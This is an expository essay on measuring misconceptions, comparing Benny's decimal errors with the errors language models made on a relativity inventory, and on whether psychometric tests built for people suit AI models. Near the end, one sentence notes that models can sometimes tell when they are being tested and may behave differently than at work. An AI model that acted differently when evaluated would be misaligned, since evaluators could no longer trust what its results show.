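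Erlwanger learned from talking to Benny that he converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers. Benny wrote 2/10 as 1.2, and both 4/11 and 11/4 as 1.5, and he saw nothing wrong with that. To add decimals, he added the digits and then counted the decimal places in both numbers, so 0.3 + 0.4 became 0.07. This rule for placing the point is correct for multiplication, where he got 8 × 0.4 = 3.2. An examiner who set only multiplication problems would have concluded that he understood decimals.

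The marking helped to hide all this. An aide marked Benny's answers against a key that allowed only one form of each, so 2/4 was wrong if the key had 1/2, even though Benny knew they were equal. He concluded that answers could look different and be the same, so it didn't trouble him that he got 1.0 for 2 + 0.8 but 2 8/10 for 2 + 8/10. If he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit, a process he called "a wild goose chase".

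Erlwanger asked Benny to explain his answers, at first without correcting him or hinting at which were right. Benny's rules were consistent, and they persisted through eight weeks of twice-weekly remedial lessons. When Erlwanger interviewed him again five weeks later, Benny still gave 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4, though he accepted 0.7 for 3/10 + 4/10 because that problem had no decimals in it. Measuring things did more to make him doubt his rules. He knew that his height and a friend's, 157.5 and 145.5 centimetres, added up to 303.0 centimetres, but his rule gave 30.30.

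Benny is a single case, so we can't tell from him how many pupils get by this way. But he had a wrong idea that explains many answers and predicts new ones, which is what this kind of examiner looks for.

### Chatbots on published inventories

Language models learn from what people write, so we might expect them to repeat people's mistakes, and early chatbots seemed to. Wheeler and Scherr observed in 2023 that ChatGPT's wrong answers to physics questions often matched common student misconceptions, according to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026). If this were still true, distractors written for students would work on models too.

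Later studies found less resemblance between models and students. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 54 inventories, some in many translations, covering 35 languages. They submitted 3,662 images of the questions as a student would see them on paper. GPT-4o beat the average undergraduate who had taken the relevant course in every subject except laboratory skills. It did worse on questions that required it to interpret a picture than on those it could answer from the text alone. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that its difficulties weren't typical of students.

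GPT-4o did best in English and other European languages, but the questions that were hard in one language were mostly hard in the others, so awkward phrasing in a single language is less likely to have caused most of the errors. This pattern doesn't show whether GPT-4o had a misconception or misread the picture, because a translated question tests the same concept and usually has the same picture. Many of the inventories had been public for years, so GPT-4o may have trained on some of the questions.

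### An inventory the models had not seen

Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem by using an unpublished inventory, which researchers at the University of Trento had developed to test relativity in classical mechanics. This kind of relativity concerns how motion looks to observers who are themselves moving, and doesn't involve Einstein's theory. The inventory has 21 multiple-choice questions, many with hand-drawn pictures, and 267 first-year physics students had taken it. Its questions and distractors were new, though the physics is standard textbook material.

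Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave an English translation to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 1,890 answers. The model had to describe the picture, then reason about the physics, then choose a letter. The researchers judged whether each description was right, whether the physics was right, and whether the letter followed from the reasoning.

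The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the questions and on the whole inventory. In the main study, GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, because OpenAI didn't let the researchers control how much the answers varied when that mode was on. Both Gemini models could reason at length. Tufino and colleagues later reran GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Students |
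|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crossing a river | 93 | 40 | 0 | 13 | 84 |
| Liquid on a slope without friction | 100 | 100 | 7 | 90 | 21 |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | 57 | 33 | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| Pendulum in free fall | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 31 |
| All 21 questions | 97 | 89 | 73 | 86 | 62 |

All three models did better than the students overall, and they got about half of the questions right every time or almost every time. Their errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-5.2 gave 168 wrong answers in the main study, 114 of them on four questions. On each of the four, most of its errors came from misreading the picture. Nearly all of the Gemini models' errors also began with a misread picture.

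In the question about the drone, a model can misread the picture, apply the physics correctly and still get the wrong answer. Alice is in a boat moving steadily along a river, and Roberto is sitting on a bridge. A drone flies straight across the river. The task is to decide whether the drone's speed relative to Alice is greater than, less than or the same as its speed relative to Roberto, or whether the answer depends on speeds that aren't given.

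For Alice, the drone moves across the river and also falls behind her. These two motions are at right angles, so the speed she measures is always greater than the drone's speed across the river. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, she measures √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second, but we don't need these numbers to answer the question.

GPT-5.2 answered every time that one would need to know the speeds. In all 30 descriptions, it said the drone was flying partly along the river, in the boat's direction. If the drone did fly like that, with a speed of u along the river and w across it, while the boat moved at b, the drone's speed would be √(u² + w²) for Roberto and √((u − b)² + w²) for Alice. The second is greater only if b is more than 2u, so GPT-5.2 was right that one would need to know the speeds for the motion it described, but it had described the motion wrongly.

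Gemini 3 Pro made the same misreading in many runs. It sometimes chose the same answer as GPT-5.2 and sometimes answered that the drone would be slower for Alice, often because it assumed boats are slower than drones.

As with students, a model's correct answer may hide a mistake. On the frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the pictured scene wrongly in 23 of 30 runs but answered correctly in all of them, because its mistake only affected one of the wrong options. In one run on the slope with friction, GPT-5.2 concluded that the water surface would be steeper than the slope itself, which is impossible, but then misread the options and picked the right one.

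### Do models make the students' mistakes?

If the models shared the students' misconceptions, they should have tended to choose the same wrong answers. On the six questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong most often, its most common wrong answer was never the students' most common one. On the drone question, only 9 per cent of students made even the most common mistake, and GPT-5.2 always chose a different wrong option. Some mistakes did match on easier questions, including one where all three models had the same most common wrong answer as the students.

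Tufino and colleagues also found that the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. They measured this with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the proportion of answers that went to each option. If every answer is the same, H is 0, and if two options get half the answers each, H is 1. Over the 21 questions, each model's entropy was significantly lower than the students'. The researchers took this as a sign that the errors of models and students have different causes.

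The figures don't show this on their own. Entropy is also 0 when every answer is right, so a test-taker who scores higher will usually have lower entropy, whatever causes the remaining errors. The study also compares one model answering 30 times with 267 people answering once each. Students hold different beliefs, so their answers spread over several options. A single student might be as consistent as GPT-5.2, since the students Halloun and Hestenes interviewed nearly always repeated their earlier answers. A fair comparison would need many different models, or a few students who took the same test repeatedly.

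The 30 runs do show that GPT-5.2 got this version of the drone question wrong almost every time, so its failure was not bad luck. But all 30 runs used the same question and picture, so they are very little evidence of how the model would do on other questions about relative speed.

The distractors the models chose, and what they wrote before choosing them, are better evidence that the causes differ. The students saw the same pictures, and 84 per cent of them answered the drone question correctly. GPT-5.2 also correctly answered other questions that required combining velocities, so it's hard to argue that it had a false belief about how they combine.

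### Telling the causes apart

Wording can produce errors that look just as systematic. In the English translation, the first question described a reference frame as "comoving" with a body. In some discussions of Einstein's theory, that word has a special meaning that the original Italian phrase lacks. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97 per cent of runs, although 87 per cent of the students had answered the Italian version correctly. When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 80 per cent. Both Gemini models answered correctly every time with either word.

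After a one-word improvement to the wording, GPT-5.2 failed in only a fifth of its runs. It would therefore have been mostly wrong, though perhaps not entirely, to conclude from the first set of answers alone that the model didn't understand reference frames.

The pendulum question, about how a weight on a rigid rod moves once the pendulum is in free fall, comes closest to revealing a misconception. To someone falling with it, the weight seems to have no gravity acting on it, so the rod keeps it moving in a circle at a steady speed. GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly in all 30 runs, but in 12 of them it argued that the circular motion couldn't continue and that the weight would move in a straight line. None of the options was a straight line, so it chose a parabola as the closest.

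This is a mistake about physics, but it is too inconsistent to count as a misconception. GPT-5.2 avoided it in the other 18 runs, and made no errors on the question once it could reason before answering. Benny, by contrast, gave the same wrong answer to 0.3 + 0.4 after weeks of lessons. Tufino and colleagues call GPT-5.2's grasp of the physics "fragile rather than absent", which seems fair.

They suggest that extra reasoning corrects mistakes in physics but not misread pictures. The pendulum and drone questions fit this pattern, but the frictionless slope question fits it less well. GPT-5.2 usually got that question wrong by misreading the picture, yet high reasoning raised its accuracy from 7 to 90 per cent. An examiner therefore can't identify the cause of an error just by checking whether more reasoning corrects it.

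We learn more by changing one feature of the question at a time. The table shows what we would expect for a question like the one about the drone.

| Change | Misconception about relative speed | Misread picture | Misunderstood word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the scene from directly above | Still wrong | Probably right | Still wrong |
| Replace the doubtful word | Still wrong | Still wrong | Right |
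| Ask in plain words about a bird flying north and a cyclist riding east | Wrong in the way the misconception predicts | Right | Right |

Tufino and colleagues ran the second kind of test when they replaced "comoving", but they didn't try the drone question without its picture. Their evidence that the models misread the picture is what the models wrote, and they point out that a written description doesn't show how a model processed the image. A text version of the question would be a simple way to check.

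The examiner should avoid giving the answer away. Adding "the drone flies at right angles to the boat" to the question would correct any misreading of the picture, but it would also reveal which fact matters. It would be better to show the model the picture in a separate conversation and ask only which way the drone is flying.

A new version of a model can make an error disappear before anyone has explained it. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so Tufino and colleagues ran a further check on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with slightly different settings. Accuracy rose from 13 to 100 per cent on one question and fell from 40 to 17 per cent on the drone question. Examiners of models therefore have to test each new version again, whereas Hestenes and colleagues thought that physics teachers needn't repeat the interviews with every class, because students everywhere have the same misconceptions.

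Some researchers have nevertheless begun to compile lists of models' misconceptions. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and identified 51 recurring patterns of error. Programmers can use such a list to know which mistakes to watch for. But errors can also recur because the questions share a confusing phrase or because the models learned from the same faulty examples. By the BUGGY standard, a pattern is a misconception only if it also predicts the wrong answers to new questions.

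We could apply this standard to GPT-5.2's mistake about the pendulum. If the model believes that nothing can keep moving in a circle without gravity, it should also be wrong about a ball that an astronaut whirls on a string in an orbiting space station. It should say that the ball will stop circling even though the string holds. If it correctly says that the ball will keep circling, it doesn't hold that belief in general, and the examiner has to look for a narrower explanation.

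## Should models be given tests designed for people?

The physicists who wrote the Force Concept Inventory had already studied how students misunderstand forces, so they had some idea of what a student's score meant. A language model may go wrong in other ways, so the same score may mean something else. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare a model taking a human test to a robot arm wearing a heart-rate monitor. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot had died. They conclude in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that researchers need new tests made for AI.

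In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly recommend the theory that examiners use to build and score tests. Sühr and colleagues object to the tests themselves, so it is possible to agree with both, even though they seem to take opposite views.

### Human tests and human test theory

Test developers usually start with an ability, such as algebra, and write questions that should depend on it. They try the questions on a sample of the people the test is for, check whether the answers vary together as expected, and replace questions that don't fit. The results hold only for people like those in the sample. The SAT, an American college admission test, would be unsuitable for assessing young children, and Sühr and colleagues see a similar mistake in using it to measure a language model.

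Zhuang and colleagues are more concerned with how to analyse the answers. Most benchmarks give every question equal weight, however easy or badly written it is. They recommend item response theory, a method used in large exams, which estimates the properties of each question from the answers. In one common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability T answers correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(T − d))),

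where d is the question's difficulty, k is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. Take a question with four options, so that c is 0.25, and let d and k both be 1. A test-taker with an ability of −1 has a 34 per cent chance of getting it right, one with an ability of 1 has a 62.5 per cent chance, and one with an ability of 3 has a 91 per cent chance.

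An adaptive test uses these estimates to choose each question based on the earlier answers. This resembles a viva, except that the questions come from a prepared bank. A strong model can skip most of the easy questions, from which the examiner would learn little. Zhuang and colleagues cite a study that picked 50 questions from a benchmark of nearly 1,000 and ranked models in almost the same order as the full benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.9, so about 95 of every 100 pairs of models came out in the same order. The method can also expose faulty questions. If weak models get a question right more often than strong ones do, the answer key may be wrong.

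The methods of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, don't require a test designed for people. Zhuang and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each question from models' answers, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for models, and the reverse. Some models, for example, have had trouble telling whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger. They leave open whether the theory developed for people fully applies to AI or whether researchers will need a separate "Machine Psychometrics". Sühr and colleagues want to use psychometric methods to build new tests.

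In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) recommended psychometric methods for testing AI but warned against simply reusing tests designed for people. Quick thinking, for example, is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually respond faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

The two position papers still differ over what the resulting number means. Zhuang and colleagues call it an ability and expect it to predict performance on new questions, because most language models share a basic design, training method and much of their training data. Sühr and colleagues think models may do well on many benchmarks just because they are large and had a lot of training, which may not be the same as intelligence. They also point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Extra training that improves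 a model's law score could therefore raise its average nearly six times as much as an equal improvement in chemistry, and it would be odd to call this a gain in general intelligence.

### When a question works differently for two groups

Sühr and colleagues say that before comparing people with models, researchers should check for measurement invariance. A simple equation shows what this involves:

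Xᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢT + eᵢ.

Here Xᵢ is the score on question i and T is the test-taker's ability. The number aᵢ reflects how easy the question is, bᵢ is how much the score depends on ability, and eᵢ is random error. A test is invariant if a person and a model with the same T are equally likely to get any given score on each question. This requires aᵢ, bᵢ and the distribution of eᵢ to be the same for both groups.

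Suppose a question is worth ten marks and we measure ability from 0 to 10. The table shows two ways the question might work differently for models.

| Group | a | b | Average score if T = 5 | Average score if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Models that find the picture confusing | −1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Models whose answers depend little on the ability | 4 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

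In the first case, a person with an ability of 5 scores 5 on average, while a model with the same ability scores 3. An examiner who knew only how people's scores depend on ability would solve 3 = 1 + 0.8T and estimate the model's ability as 2.5, half its true value. The other case is easier to miss because people and models with an ability of 5 have the same average score, so comparing those averages would not reveal the problem. But a model with an ability of 9 would score only 5.8 on average, and the examiner would estimate its ability as 6.

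Developers of tests for people also check whether some questions are easier for test-takers with a particular background. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) demonstrates this check on a first-year university mathematics exam.

Sühr and colleagues tested a statement from a personality questionnaire, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. The standardised loading (b), which measures how strongly answers to the statement are related to open-mindedness, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which is 36 per cent for the people and 6 per cent for GPT-4.

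Even if the averages had been similar, the models might not have been answering as people do. People's average scores on such questionnaires are often near the middle of the scale, and some statements are scored in reverse. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second. Its average of 3 looks like an ordinary person's, even though the model only picked the same option twice.

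The evidence from exam questions is harder to interpret than the evidence from personality questionnaires. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of the 1,031 questions in a Brazilian national test. That doesn't show a failure of invariance, because a more able group finds every question easier. To test for one, we would need to know whether some questions were unusually easy or hard for models compared with the rest.

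Researchers have found such questions when all the test-takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers in English with their answers to the same questions in other languages. After a correction for the overall difference between the languages, on average 48.3 per cent of the questions tested in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English. For MMLU the figure was 31.8 per cent. Across both benchmarks, the change in difficulty of these questions altered the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. Poor translation may explain some of these differences, as it did when "comoving" misled GPT-5.2 in the relativity inventory.

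Even a careful check has a blind spot, because nobody can observe T directly. Researchers estimate it from the answers to the other questions. Suppose that some advantage has the same effect on models' scores as an extra s points of ability. The equation then gives

aᵢ + bᵢ(T + s) = (aᵢ + bᵢs) + bᵢT.

The left side describes models with more ability, and the right side describes models that find every question easier. The scores are identical, so the test alone can't distinguish the two. A leak of the whole benchmark into the training data might raise scores in roughly this way and go undetected by the check. An examiner would need an outside comparison, such as a parallel test.

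### What counts as one candidate?

The researchers treated 100 runs of GPT-4 as a population of people, which they acknowledge is open to dispute. GPT-4's answers varied because the program chooses its words partly at random, whereas answers in a human population vary because people differ. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might also produce a strange pattern. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, which the researchers had to leave out of the analysis. Their result is a good reason not to use the questionnaire in this way, but it doesn't show whether the questionnaire could distinguish one model from another.

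To find that out, researchers would have to treat each model as an individual and test many of them. It isn't clear which models they should include. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, listed about 4,500, but many were modified versions of a few originals, so counting them all separately would give a few model families too much weight. *AI Cartography* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for this. The population of models also changes quickly. In item response theory, an ability score of 1.6 can mean 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models used to calibrate the test, which becomes less impressive as better models appear.

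A single model can also run with different settings. GPT-5.2 scored 73 per cent on the relativity inventory with reasoning off and about 86 per cent with it on. This narrowed the gap with Gemini 3 Pro, which had reasoning on throughout, from about 15 points to about 3. We could treat the two versions as different candidates, or as one candidate under different exam conditions, like a student with and without scrap paper.

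The choice of what counts as a test-taker can affect a study's conclusions. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard and counted each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Zhu had predicted that this share would fall by at least 15 percentage points after a correction for the models' release dates.

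The share fell by 14.9 points, so the prediction failed. When Zhu counted each model only once, the share fell by 24.1 points and the prediction succeeded. Neither conclusion is secure, because the 95 per cent interval around the 14.9-point fall runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

How to count a model tested with reasoning both on and off depends on what someone wants to know. A school that will run the model with reasoning off needs the score for that setting. But a researcher who wants to know how widely a pattern holds shouldn't count the two settings as independent cases.

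### What benchmark makers report

Adopting test theory would greatly change how researchers work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which they found by searching papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts recorded what each benchmark's developers had done.

| What the authors did | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2 |
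| Gave some evidence that it measured this | 53.4 |
| Took questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2 |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2 |
| Compared models with people | 32.4 |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 |

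The reviewers considered 47.8 per cent of the definitions contested, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. These counts are approximate, because when two reviewers read each of 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

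In their review, Bean and colleagues describe a problem that a benchmark can have when it borrows from a human exam. If students may not use calculators, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems then doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which language models have had trouble with. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they want more explanation from anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

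### Theory and statistics

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* for a stricter way of showing what a benchmark measures, which begins with a theory of the ability being tested. The theory, called a nomological network, sets out how that ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. A theory of reasoning might predict that models that reason well also have good working memory, but are no better than others at emotional intelligence. Researchers would then write tests for each ability, give them to many models and check the predictions.

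Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues hold that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Sühr and colleagues adopt this definition, which makes it very hard to defend a human test for models, since someone would first have to show that models have the human attribute. Herman and Choi use the other account, in which validity depends on whether evidence supports each conclusion drawn from a score. Freiesleben objects that this account doesn't explain what a word like "reasoning" means.

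Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, because readers will take "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. Sühr and colleagues would rather look for the traits that distinguish models. A theory of human abilities may not fit models, and when the scores contradict it, researchers can't tell straight away whether the theory or the test is wrong. Predictions that two abilities are unrelated may be especially hard to confirm. In Zhu's data, every pair of the 12 benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

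In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) analysed models' scores on 19 tasks statistically. A single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the scores shared. This factor also tracked the size of the models, so Kearns built a new statistical model that includes size. It gave two large factors, of 41 and 36 per cent. However, a version that rescaled the scores in the same way but left out size gave almost the same split, so the rescaling may explain most of the change. The new statistical model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

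A factor that correlates with model size may still be a real ability. Children's reading scores rise with age, but a reading test doesn't just measure age. Larger models may score higher because they are more capable, and a correlation with size doesn't rule this out.

### Useful predictions without a human trait

A test designed for people can help someone choose a model to summarise reports if models with higher scores write better summaries, whether or not those models have the trait that the test measures in people. Schroeder and colleagues make a similarly modest claim for their school science benchmark, saying that its scores reflect performance and not underlying competence.

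Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can rank models reliably. They cite a study in which researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests, and the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed much the same. But they add that rankings are stable only if the models had the same training data, which is rarely true of competing chatbots. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. For example, GPT-4's score on written medical cases was a poor guide to how well it did when it had to question the patient itself.

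Examiners can check whether people's exam scores predict how they do later. SAT scores, for example, correlate with success at college. Fauss (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, points out in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* that a model with a high SAT score won't enrol in college, and one that passes the bar exam won't represent clients in court. The evidence that supports these exams for people therefore doesn't apply to models. The scores may still predict something about models, and researchers could test this by giving the same legal work to models with different bar exam scores and asking lawyers to mark the results without knowing which model wrote what.

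Until someone does this, passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model is safe to use for legal work. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing cases that an AI system had invented. They don't show that exam results misled the lawyers, but the incident illustrates the problem. Few people who pass the bar exam invent cases, so examiners have little reason to test for it.

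*CivWorldBench* (2026) provides some evidence on other kinds of test by comparing models' scores in simulated worlds with how well they forecast real events. The correlations on three forecasting benchmarks were between 0.79 and 0.95, but each comparison included only four to six models. With four models, even a correlation of 0.9 could easily be due to chance. The correlation for the combined comparisons was 0.73, which was statistically significant.

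Zhu tested whether a model's scores on other benchmarks could predict its results on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. A simple average of the model's scores on the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variation. A more detailed summary with three factors raised this to 81 per cent, though the advantage disappeared under some other prediction methods. A model's release date and scale alone predicted 46 per cent. The figures are encouraging, but the 11 benchmarks always included the other three work-like ones, which probably made prediction easier. All the results came from the same leaderboard, and none came from actual jobs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the relationship between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped".

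Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so their behaviour in an exam may differ from their behaviour at work.

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by testing a model on the job it is meant to do. Fauss gives the example of a company that uses a language model for customer service and must test each new one before using it. Over time, the company can add the kinds of request that earlier models handled badly, so the test better predicts how the next model will do. But such tests are often private and narrow, and a good result in customer service wouldn't show that the model could do the company's accounts.
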